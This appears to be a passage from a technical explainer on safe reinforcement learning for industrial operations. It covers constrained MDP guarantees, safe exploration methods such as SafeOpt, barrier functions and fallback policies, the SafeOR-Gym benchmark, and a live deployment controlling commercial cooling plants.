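The guarantees differ in how quickly the average violation must fall. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on strong violation that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but its algorithm needs heavy computation. The bound for the faster 2024 algorithm grows with the number of episodes to the power 0.93. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the average violation takes four times as many episodes under the 2023 bound and about 20,000 times as many under the 2024 bound.

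Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, prove a bound on strong violation that hardly grows, however long the agent learns. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, gives the agent a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. The warehouse might start with a limit of 3.5 percent and gradually raise it toward 5. At 3.5 percent the best mixture earns $101 per product-week, so the stricter limit costs $3,000 a week at first. Reward also improves slowly in the theory, where halving the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME only on small simulated problems.

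Changing how the price moves can also stop good periods from cancelling bad ones. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends its algorithm to strong violation partly by adding up only the positive estimated violations, so a safe episode doesn't offset earlier violations. If the warehouse applied this method to its simple price update, the price would rise to $2.10 and stay there. The agent would then run the full rule permanently, which would end the violations but give up the $104 that a steady mixture could earn.

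None of these results guarantees that the agent will stay within the limits from the first week. Müller and colleagues explain that an agent in an unknown constrained MDP needs additional information to explore without violations, because otherwise it may not know an action is unsafe until it tries it. For the warehouse, that information could be the full rule's long record of 2 percent.

### Nine operations problems

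Most tests of these methods involve simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents nine test problems from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling, and compares eight algorithms on them. Three use a Lagrange multiplier, and a fourth, SAC-PID, uses the controller of Stooke and colleagues. CPO and a related method restrict each policy update, another alternates between raising reward and reducing violations, and the last adds a penalty that grows with violations.

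The table gives the average reward followed by the violation score for CPO, SAC-PID and TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian performed best overall. Ramanujam and colleagues treated a violation score of up to 25 as acceptable. Units differ between problems, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Problem | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | SAC-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory in a supply chain | 7,303 / 0 | 7,198 / 0 | 5,556 / 0 |
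| Switching power generators on and off | −236,553 / 6 | −218,334 / 9 | −221,922 / 42 |
| Batteries on a power grid | −95,198 / 0 | −90,266 / 0 | −100,407 / 2,122 |
| Expanding a power system | −313 / 0 | −352 / 0 | −403 / 10,725 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,284 / 30 | −1,273 / 20 | −274 / 11,461 |
| Blending materials | 0 / 190 | 0 / 190 | 225 / 33,101 |
| Production with fixed equipment | −31 / 71 | −12 / 71 | −15 / 83 |
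| Production with a choice of equipment | −37 / 71 | −11 / 71 | −15 / 81 |
| Air separation plant | −7,295 / 25,563 | −7,338 / 16,019 | −7,871 / 16,714 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had an acceptable score on five of the nine problems, CPO on four and SAC-PID on one. None of the eight algorithms had an acceptable score on blending, either production problem or the air separation plant. These problems had no random events, and demand and prices followed a fixed course. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to yes-or-no decisions and non-linear limits, because a small change in an action can make a whole schedule infeasible.

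The inventory problem is the most similar to the warehouse. All eight algorithms stayed within its limits, but the best earned only 7,599, about a third less than the 11,266 earned by an optimisation program given full information about the problem. A classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949. A manager with a similar problem should therefore tune a simple rule before training a constrained agent.

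No independent research group appears to have published results on SafeOR-Gym's nine problems yet. *SkillChain-Gym* (2026), a newer benchmark that combines production planning with staff training, cites SafeOR-Gym as related work.

### Errors in the specification

An algorithm that meets every written limit can still run the operation badly. On the inventory problem, one Lagrangian method broke no limits but had a reward of −14,387. The limits covered order sizes, stock and backlogs but not losses, so the manager would also have needed a loss budget.

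The warehouse's stockout limit has a similar gap. Five percent of 1,000 products is 50 stockouts a week, and the limit allows the same 50 products to be out of stock every week. If those are the products clinics buy, the manager needs a separate limit for them.

When an operation's purpose appears only as a limit, an agent can also earn a higher reward by failing to meet it. In the maintenance problem, the reward includes the cost of running compressors and buying outside gas, while unmet demand counts only as a violation. SAC-PID had a much better reward than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but left far more demand unmet. The manager should look at rewards only after checking that the limits hold.

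Limits that conflict cause a different failure. Suppose the manager lowers the stockout limit to 1 percent, but the best available rule, the full rule, has a stockout rate of 2 percent. With η = 0.1, the price keeps rising by at least $0.10 every week, and the agent eventually ignores profit entirely. The guarantees of Müller and colleagues and of Zuo and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly within all the limits at once. The manager can look for such a policy in past records before training starts, and should decide which limit to relax if there is none. Engineers at a live cooling plant faced the same question.

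Adding violations of several limits into one total can lead an agent to reduce some violations while increasing others, even when it could meet all the limits at once. In the blending problem, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian eliminated violations of the storage limits but increasingly broke a rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. At the air separation plant, agents that learned to stop overfilling the tanks began to miss daily deliveries. A separate multiplier and a separate report for each limit would make these trade-offs visible.

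Finally, the measured cost may be a poor proxy for what the operator cares about. At the air separation plant, some algorithms hardly ever missed a delivery, but Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to excess stock rather than to a good balance between the limits. In the warehouse, an agent could record no stockouts by keeping one unit of every product on the shelf, while customers who buy cases of 20 leave with nothing. Counting unfilled orders would be better, but customers eventually stop ordering products they expect to be missing, so the count falls as the service gets worse.

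## Keeping within the limits while learning

An agent needs some knowledge to stay within its limits from the first day, such as the full ordering rule's long record. If the agent knows one safe setting, it can move outward from there in small steps. If it has a model of the operation, it can check each action and replace any that fails. If it has a trusted policy, it can hand control to that policy when its own predictions become too uncertain.

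### Growing a safe set

A safe set contains the actions or settings that current evidence shows are within the limits. Suppose the warehouse cools its computer room with chilled water. Warmer water saves electricity, but the room must not exceed 25 °C. With supply water at 7.0 °C, the room thermometer reads 22.0 °C, accurate to within 0.3 °C. The manager knows that each extra degree of water temperature warms the room by at most 1.5 °C.

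The room could be as warm as 22.3 °C, which is 2.7 °C below the limit. Even at the steepest slope, the water would have to warm by 2.7/1.5 = 1.8 °C to bring the room to 25 °C, so every setting from 7.0 to 8.8 °C is safe. The agent tries 8.8 °C, waits for the room to settle and reads 23.5 °C. The room is then at 23.8 °C at most, and the remaining 1.2 °C allows the supply water to warm by another 0.8 °C. The safe set now extends to 9.6 °C.

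In general, the agent can add a new setting x′ if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

u(x) + L · |x′ − x| ≤ limit,

where u(x) is the highest room temperature consistent with the readings at x, and L is the steepest possible slope.

The steps shrink as the room approaches its limit. If the readings are exact and the room keeps warming at the average rate so far, 0.83 °C per degree of supply temperature, the supply water settles at about 10.2 °C. The room would not reach 25 °C until the supply water was at about 10.6 °C, so the allowance for measurement error keeps the water about 0.4 °C colder than necessary. Repeated readings can reduce this allowance if the errors average out, but not if the thermometer always reads 0.3 °C too low.

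The guarantee fails if the assumed slope is too low. Suppose the manager assumes 1.0 °C per degree when the true figure is 1.5. After the first reading, the agent will classify settings up to 9.7 °C as safe. If it goes straight to 9.7 °C, the room warms by 2.7 × 1.5 = 4.05 °C and reaches about 26 °C. Assuming too steep a slope only slows the agent down. With 3.0 °C per degree, its first step would take it to 7.9 °C.

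The agent can learn from its readings that the assumed slope is too low, but it cannot confirm that a slope is high enough. If it had stopped at 8.8 °C on the way, it would have read about 24.7 °C. Even with the largest errors in opposite directions, the room must have warmed by at least 2.1 °C over 1.8 °C of supply temperature, or 1.17 °C per degree, which rules out the assumed 1.0. But the slope could be gentle up to 9 °C and steeper at 10 °C, where the room's fans may already be running at full speed. The safe set can also become outdated. If new servers warm the room by 2 °C at every setting, 9.6 °C is no longer safe, even though the slope is the same.

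SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, automates this procedure. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it requires a known slope bound and at least one setting known to be safe. It represents the unknown effect of each setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. The margin is wider for settings far from those already tried. In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

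1. Update the estimates and extend the safe set with the slope rule.
2. Find the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best.
3. Find the safe settings where another measurement could extend the safe set.
4. Try the most uncertain setting in these two groups.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several limits, and a setting must pass the slope test for each one.

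SafeOpt looks for the best setting within the largest safe set it can reach from its starting point, as *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains. This may not be the best safe setting overall. If a fan vibrates dangerously at medium speed but runs smoothly at high speed, an agent that starts at low speed will never certify high speed as safe. SafeOpt may also waste trials, because it extends the safe set even in directions already known to be worse. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) proposes extending it only where the best setting might lie.

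Some variants drop the slope bound. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) certifies settings as safe using only the Gaussian process's margins. Those margins still depend on the model's assumption about how abruptly the effect can change.

### Larger problems

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, but in an MDP, like the simulated rover described earlier, the agent also needs a safe path to each new state and back. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adapts the slope rule to this case. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, adds a state to the safe set only if the slope rule certifies it and the agent can reach it and return through certified states. The agent explores until its uncertainty throughout the safe set is below a chosen level, then maximises reward without leaving the set.

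CoLSafe-MDP estimates the safety of each state by averaging nearby measurements. Updating the average takes the same short time regardless of the number of measurements, while the time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number. Averaging adds a permanent error because nearby states are not identical. In a test on Martian terrain, a state was safe if the ground's gradient was no more than 0.55 (29 degrees). With the published settings, the margin of error is about 0.35 after one nearby measurement and 0.15 after ten, and it never falls below 0.08.

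Murali and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit at every step with a chosen probability. Besides the slope bound and a safe starting area, they assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. This assumption is reasonable for moves on a map but not for a warehouse whose deliveries sometimes arrive late.

The Martian test used a 40-by-40 grid in which one sixth of the cells were unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for an earlier Gaussian-process method. Murali and colleagues also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the earlier method. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so this figure cannot be right as described. The speed is useful on a rover with little computing power but matters less in a warehouse, where each trial takes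 hours or weeks. CoLSafe-MDP also needs more trials because it extends the safe set more cautiously.

Another approach to large problems is to let the agent adjust only a few numbers. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first train a complete policy on logged data. The policy takes target returns as an input, so different targets produce different behaviour. In live operation, the agent changes only the targets, using Gaussian processes to adjust them cautiously. Wachi and colleagues prove that their method finds nearly the best targets while staying safe with high probability, and report that it beat competing methods on safety and reward. However, the agent can choose only among behaviours that the policy learned from the log.

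An earlier operational test involved cloud databases, which have dozens of settings, such as memory allocations, that affect their speed. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) first examined two existing tuning programs that experiment on a copy of the database. Between 50 and 70 percent of the configurations these programs recommended performed worse than the default. The tuning also hung the system twice by allocating more memory than the machine had. When the workload gradually changed, even the best configurations became worse than the default after 75 minutes.

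Zhang and colleagues' system, OnlineTune, tunes the live database. It counts a configuration as safe if performance is at least as good as the default's under the current workload. Every three minutes it measures the workload and considers configurations close to the best one found so far. It discards those whose pessimistic performance estimate falls below the default's, along with any that break rules written by experts. After several successes in a row, it widens the search.

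In tests on benchmarks and real workloads, OnlineTune made 91.0 to 99.5 percent fewer unsafe recommendations than competing methods. A tuner that picks a configuration every three minutes and chooses unsafely 60 percent of the time makes 288 unsafe choices a day. A reduction of that size would leave between 1 and 26. This may be tolerable if an unsafe choice slows a database, but not if it ruins a compressor. OnlineTune also relaxes an expert rule if the rule seems to exclude the best configurations, so an operator should specify which rules it must never relax, such as the memory limit.

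### Shields and barrier functions

A shield checks every action the agent proposes before the action takes effect. It uses a model to predict the result, lets safe actions through and replaces the others, for example with the closest safe action. The agent can use any learning method, since the shield checks only the action. Engineers at live cooling plants also filtered their agents' actions.

A shield should approve an action only if a safe action will still be available afterwards, so checking one step ahead is not enough. Suppose the computer room is at 24.0 °C and warming by 0.4 °C a minute, and colder water takes three minutes to have any effect. A shield that checks only the next minute predicts 24.4 °C and approves warmer water. But the room will reach 25.2 °C whatever the agent does next, as in the turbine simulation.

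Control barrier functions turn this requirement into a formula. Engineers define a function h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the computer room, h could be 25 minus the temperature. In a common version, every action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − k) · h(present state),

where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.2, a room that is 2.0 °C below its limit may warm by 0.4 °C in the next step, while a room that is 0.5 °C below may warm by only 0.1 °C. The room can approach the limit but never cross it, provided that the model is accurate and some available action always satisfies the condition. When cooling is delayed, h also has to take into account how fast the room is warming.

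In *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) address both conditions. They learn the model from data, specify how to construct a suitable dataset, and give a rule for designing the safety measure so that a safe action always exists within the equipment's control limits. The safeguard works with any reinforcement learning agent and has a probabilistic guarantee, and it almost eliminated violations in simulated control tasks. The dataset may be hard to obtain in a live plant if it has to include states close to the limit.

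A barrier function can also guide an agent that has no model. *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) uses one to tune the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. The agent chooses the target subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. It tries to make the heat pump efficient while meeting the demand for cooling, and the pressure after the compressor must stay below 21 bar. As the pressure approaches this limit, the barrier value rises and the agent takes smaller steps. With the published constants, the step is about 0.18 °C when the pressure is 1 bar below the limit, where exploration stops.

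In simulation, the agent started from a safe subcooling of 15 °C and reached 23.7 °C after 18 experiments, or 1.5 hours, without exceeding the pressure limit. The best value was 24.0 °C, and stopping short of it reduced the reward by about 0.1 percent. Random exploration took 25 experiments, and a method that always tried the most uncertain value took 22. Both exceeded the limit, but neither was given any information about it, and both could try any value from 3 to 40 °C.

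Garg and colleagues then ran two tests with a real vehicle on a test bench. In both, the agent stayed within the pressure limit and came within 2 percent of the best reward. The best subcooling was 14.4 °C each time, well away from the limit, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method behaves close to it. In the published figures, the stricter limit of 19 bar takes effect at a higher subcooling than the 21-bar limit, so the two values have probably been swapped.

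The method still needs prior knowledge. The agent must have a safe starting point and a way to measure the pressure, and the pressure must either always rise or always fall as subcooling increases. Garg and colleagues chose the shape of the barrier by trial and error, and they warn that steps can break the limit if the constant that scales them is too large. Choosing that constant requires knowing how strongly the system can react, much like the slope in the computer-room example.

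### A trusted policy in reserve

An operation that has run for years usually has a policy that keeps it within its limits, even if that policy is not very profitable. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent explore as long as such a policy could still take over safely. Their algorithm, SOOPER, works with a constrained MDP in which the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed d. Before each action, it checks whether

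cost so far + pessimistic cost of this action and of the trusted policy afterwards < d.

If so, the agent acts. Otherwise, the trusted policy does.

Suppose the manager decides that the computer room may spend an average of 30 minutes a day above 24 °C. By noon it has spent 12 minutes above that temperature. The agent proposes warmer water, and the model predicts that this action, followed by the trusted policy for the rest of the day, would add 10 minutes. SOOPER adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the penalty is 5 minutes, the total is 27, so the agent acts. If the proposed setting is less familiar and the penalty is 9 minutes, the total is 31, so the trusted policy takes over.

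The agent practises on a learned model of the operation. A simulated episode ends as soon as the trusted policy would take over, and the agent receives as reward a cautious estimate of the total that policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can safely collect more reward itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and the resulting data make later checks less pessimistic.

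Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, whereas several earlier methods guarantee only a good final policy. The proofs assume a trusted policy that is safe in every model consistent with prior knowledge, and known bounds on how abruptly the system can change. The theoretical penalty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99, so with a long horizon even slight uncertainty can cause the trusted policy to take over.

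Older algorithms also used backup policies or emergency stops. According to Wendl and colleagues, the guarantee for one of them, SAILR, depends on the backup policy taking over less often as time goes on, but nobody has established when this happens. Another, MASE, relies on an emergency stop that can freeze the situation in any state, which a warehouse with goods in transit does not have.

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues represented the model with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction. The more the networks disagree, the more uncertain the model is. Four algorithms were tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the trusted policy had trained on, and only SOOPER stayed within the limits on every task. It also stayed within the limit when controlling a simulated pole from 64-by-64-pixel images. In another test, the trusted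 policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps. The warehouse, which records 1,000 product-weeks of data a week, would need 38 years to record that many.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a trusted policy from a simulator. On average over five runs, SOOPER met the safety limit throughout and, after training on the real car, earned about twice as much reward as the trusted policy. The test used real hardware, but only in short episodes that started afresh each time. They say that learning without resets is an open problem, as are limits that apply to particular states instead of expected totals.

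Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the uncertainty penalty with a set of possible models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws models at random from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in every one of them. The guarantee holds if at least one of the models is close enough to the real system. If each random model has a probability p of being close enough, the number of models needed for a failure probability of δ is

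M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 5 percent and p = 10 percent, 29 models are enough. But a model has to be close for every variable that describes the system, so if the probability is 10 percent for each of five variables, p falls to 1 in 100,000 and the bound rises to about 300,000 models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large but report that far fewer models are enough in practice. The extra safety margin also grows with the square of the episode's length.

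SBSRL requires that each policy be expected to gather at least a minimum amount of information, and it uses no exploration bonus. When no safe policy meets this requirement, exploration ends, which gives a live operation a clear stopping point. The final policy is nearly the best the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. A better policy may lie beyond an unsafe region, as with the fan that vibrates at medium speed.

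In simulations of a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode. When Vignola and colleagues enforced the limit only on the average model, the agent broke it on both tasks. They found a similar difference on the race car, in three runs that started from recorded driving data. The car's model used 45 measurements and an ensemble instead of a Gaussian process, so the proof does not cover that experiment.

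### When uncertainty estimates are wrong

A fallback comes too late if the model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this can happen with a widely used type of model that learns from images. The model compresses each image into a short description, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. The researchers trained models on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task, and examined 50-step predictions.

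Disagreement among the networks in the ensemble reliably detected a single unfamiliar step. Over longer predictions, however, the model tended to drift back toward situations common in its training data. The networks then agreed again, even though their predictions were becoming less accurate. When the familiar situations also brought high rewards, the model overestimated the return.

In a cooling plant, such a model might have learned from years of data in which the room always returned to 22 °C after a disturbance. If a pump then fails, every network in the ensemble may predict the usual return to 22 °C while the room keeps warming. Requiring a policy to be safe under each network's predictions would not help, because the networks all make the same mistake.

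The problem may be smaller for plants that rely on thermometers and pressure gauges. Berger and colleagues also examined an ensemble that predicts physical measurements. Its predictions became unstable far from its training data, and its uncertainty rose, as it should. They caution that their evidence for the drift comes from inspecting plots and is not definitive. Wendl and colleagues found ensembles reliable in their experiments, but only one of their tasks used images, and that task used a different type of model.

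*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) describes a related fault, in which existing uncertainty estimates stay low for exactly what the model has never encountered. Its remedy attaches an uncertainty measure to every predicted state and lets the uncertainty accumulate over the prediction, so the agent relies less on uncertain predictions. The paper reports that this measure detected a changed environment when the 17 others it was compared with barely reacted or moved in the wrong direction. It did so only after the change was observed, so an agent could still base its first action on outdated predictions.

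A manager can check uncertainty estimates on past data before relying on them. If a model gives 95 percent ranges, about 5 of every 100 outcomes should fall outside them. The manager should run this check over the whole period that a fallback decision covers, because a model that is reliable for one step can be wrong over 50 steps. The manager should check days with heat waves or equipment faults separately, leaving them out of the training data. If the records contain only ten such days and the ranges were right on all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

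### Matching the method to the operation

The table compares what each method needs and what it has handled. "High probability" means a probability the user chooses, and it applies only if the assumptions hold.

| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Guarantee | Problems handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting and a slope bound | Every trial is safe, with high probability | A few settings |
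| CoLSafe-MDP (Murali and colleagues) | Safe starting states, a slope bound and the exact effect of each move | Every step is safe, with high probability | Grids of 400 and 1,600 cells |
| Target returns (Wachi and colleagues) | Logged data for training a policy | Safe, with high probability | A full policy, adjusted through a few targets |
| OnlineTune (Zhang and colleagues) | The default configuration, its performance and expert rules | No guarantee for every trial, but far fewer unsafe choices in tests | Databases with many settings |
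| Learned safeguard (Zhao and colleagues) | A suitable dataset and a well-designed safety measure | The system stays in the safe region, with a stated probability | Simulated control tasks |
| Barrier-limited steps (Garg and colleagues) | A safe start, a measurable limit and a suitable step size | No proof, but no violations in three test cases | One setting of a heat pump |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A safe policy and bounds on the system's behaviour | Expected cost is within the limit in every episode, with high probability | Simulated robots, images and a race car |
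| SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) | A prior model and at least one policy that is safe under it | Expected cost is within the limit in every episode, with high probability | Simulated tasks and a race car with 45 measurements |

The slope rule suits the computer room best because the room has one setting and a strict temperature limit. The manager can check the arithmetic by hand, and a wrong slope is easier to notice than a fault in a neural network. The agent can start with a slope well above any in the records, though this means a few extra days of small steps.

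Ordering 1,000 products involves too many combinations for a safe set, but the warehouse has a baseline policy that could take over from the agent. The manager has to check that this policy would be safe starting from the stock levels the agent leaves, not just from the usual ones. If the agent cuts an order and the shelf is nearly empty, the baseline policy's next order may arrive a week too late to prevent a stockout. The manager must therefore check before the agent cuts the order, while an order can still arrive in time.

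## Learning to control cooling plants in two live facilities

The cooling plant of a large building has about a dozen settings that affect one another, whereas the warehouse's computer room has only one. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, let a learning agent control two such plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

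A chiller plant sends cold water through a building, and the water returns warm. Chillers move the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it to the outside air. Colder water from the towers makes the chillers more efficient, but the towers use more power to produce it, so the balance that uses the least power overall changes with the weather and the demand for cooling. The baseline policy was a set of hand-written rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing target temperatures and flows.

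Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements, which the engineers had selected from 176, and chose values for 12 variables, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

The agent also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could always meet the limits on actions, such as a permitted range for a chiller's temperature setting, by checking an action before sending it. It could only predict whether an action would meet the limits on readings, because a reading such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building depends partly on the weather and on how many people are inside. Some small violations of these limits were acceptable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to decide how large a penalty each should carry. They therefore had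 the agent discard risky actions instead of penalizing it for violations.

### How the agent chose an action

The agent's model was an ensemble of ten neural networks. For each action, every network predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach. The agent used the average of the ten predictions as its estimate and their standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty. It then did the following:

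1. Generate up to about 100,000 candidate actions that meet all the limits on actions.
2. Discard every candidate whose predicted reading, plus α times the uncertainty, exceeds a limit. The engineers set α to 1.
3. In 95 percent of decisions, exploit: take the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use plus uncertainty.
4. In the other 5 percent, explore: subtract the uncertainty from the predicted energy use and choose at random, with a higher probability for lower totals.

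Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 10 °C and the agent is comparing three candidates. The figures are invented, and energy is in arbitrary units.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted energy | 500 ± 10 | 470 ± 50 | 450 ± 20 |
| Predicted temperature (°C) | 9.0 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 0.6 | 9.7 ± 0.8 |
| Temperature plus uncertainty (°C) | 9.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Energy total when exploiting | 510 | 520 | Discarded |
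| Energy total when exploring | 490 | 420 | Discarded |

C has the lowest predicted energy use, but the agent discards it because its temperature could reach 10.5 °C. When exploiting, the agent picks A, because B might use as much as 520. When exploring, it favours B, which might use as little as 420. In the published formula, each candidate's probability is proportional to e^(−0.01 × total), so B would have a 67 percent chance of being chosen in these units. If the trial confirms that B uses about 470 and the uncertainty falls to 20, B's total for exploitation drops to 490, and the agent then picks B over A when exploiting.

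The agent therefore explores using optimistic estimates of energy use but still uses pessimistic estimates for the limits. An ordinary ε-greedy agent with the same 5 percent exploration rate would pick C as often as A or B when exploring. At 288 decisions a day, this rate gives about 14 exploratory actions a day.

One standard deviation is a small margin. If the prediction errors are normally distributed and the uncertainty estimate is correct, B still has a 9 percent chance of exceeding 10 °C, and a candidate that only just passes has a 16 percent chance. The ten networks may also all make the same error. Unlike the safe-set methods, the filter has no proven probability of staying within the limits.

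The 15-minute horizon was also too short for some decisions. One limit allowed a chiller to switch on and off at most once in two hours, so before turning one off, the agent would have had to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The engineers instead wrote rules for how many chillers to run and let the agent choose the remaining settings. They also did not let it choose the order in which the chillers ran, because balancing their running times takes several weeks.

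### Logs in which the actions hardly vary

The engineers had no accurate simulator, but they had several months of records from the old rules. Despite their number, these records were of limited use because the rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings never changed.

Suppose the chilled water was set to 6 °C in every record, and the plant used 500 units of energy under certain conditions. One model predicts 500 at any setting. Another predicts 500 at 6 °C and 20 less for each degree above that. Both fit the records perfectly, but at 8 °C they predict 500 and 460. More records at 6 °C would not show which is right.

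Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often depended only on the state and not on the actions. Its average error on the old records was still low, because the actions in them hardly varied. But an agent cannot choose between actions by comparing their predicted energy use if the prediction is the same for every action. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves.

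The engineers therefore built what they called unit tests for the model. Each test takes one record, changes a single action in it and compares the change in the prediction with the change the engineers expect. For example, past data showed that two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 700 kW of cooling, but less when it needs about 2,800 kW. A model that predicts no difference fails the test. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and past data, and combined the test results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

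To improve it, they restricted each part of the model to the inputs that mattered most for its predictions, and accepted a higher average error in some cases. One limitation of the tests is that a model scores worse when it correctly predicts something the engineers do not expect.

Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The engineers solved this by training it only on data from periods when the agent was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules. Luo and colleagues suspect that the number of pumps and other conditions had changed together so consistently in the old records that the model could not separate their effects.

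A Google experiment on a data-centre server floor measured the value of deliberate variation more directly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues trained an agent to control the fans and water valves of several dozen air-cooling units. For three hours, each fan speed and valve opening followed a random walk, changing every 30 seconds by a random amount up to a fixed maximum and always staying within a range that past data suggested was safe.

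The researchers then compared three models, each of which controlled the floor for about a day:

| Training data | Average cost of fan power and water |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110 |
| A week of logs from the old controllers | 118 |
| Three hours of always taking the action that looked best | 140 |

The figures cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. The model trained on random exploration had the lowest cooling cost, although the old logs contained 56 times as much data. The old controllers kept the cooled air at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn this offset instead of the effect of opening a valve. Variation alone was not enough, since the greedy controller's data covered a wider range of settings than the old logs but gave the worst result.

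Each model ran for only one day, and the incoming water was somewhat warmer on the greedy model's day. The models still ranked in the same order in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that the researchers examined. The result agrees with the SPIBB grid tests, where varied data also helped more than a longer log.

Luo and colleagues had to gather varied data more slowly. Each plant produced only about 300 records a day, while its manager expected the agent to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks. The engineers retrained the model every day with the latest data, so the trials tested a series of slightly different policies rather than a single finished one.

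### Conflicting limits and the fallback controller

Facility managers can usually recognise a violation when they see one, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits were complicated. One capped a temperature using nested minimums and maximums of six measurements and chosen values.

The limits sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. For example, one limit might require the supply water to be at most 7 °C, while another forbids chiller settings below 8 °C when demand is low. At low demand, there may be no setting that satisfies both. Luo and colleagues traced several such conflicts and worked with Trane to remove them.

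A limit can also be too strict without ruling out every action. The engineers found such cases by regularly comparing the agent's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that the agent preferred but was not allowed to take. If the plant has often run that way without trouble, the limit is probably too strict. The engineers relaxed these limits too, with Trane's agreement.

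The old rules remained available throughout. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the agent's actions, and control went back to the old rules automatically if the agent produced no action or broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. The engineers and Trane could also switch the agent off at any time, and only a person could switch it back on. The building management system could also modify an unsafe action before it reached the equipment.

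These precautions also depended on the sensors. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main supply thermometer, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get supply water at the 45 °F limit. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F too warm until the model adjusted. Operators should therefore treat recalibrating a sensor as a change to the plant and consider returning to the old rules until the agent has new data.

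### Three months of alternating days

In a three-month switchback experiment, the agent and the old rules controlled each plant on alternate days. The engineers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other. They then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within the same group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

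One plant used about 9 percent less energy under the agent than under the old rules, and the other used 13 percent less. Trane's engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so the agent might save more at an ordinary plant. The improvement was larger in cool weather and at low loads, probably because the agent has fewer choices when equipment is running near full capacity.

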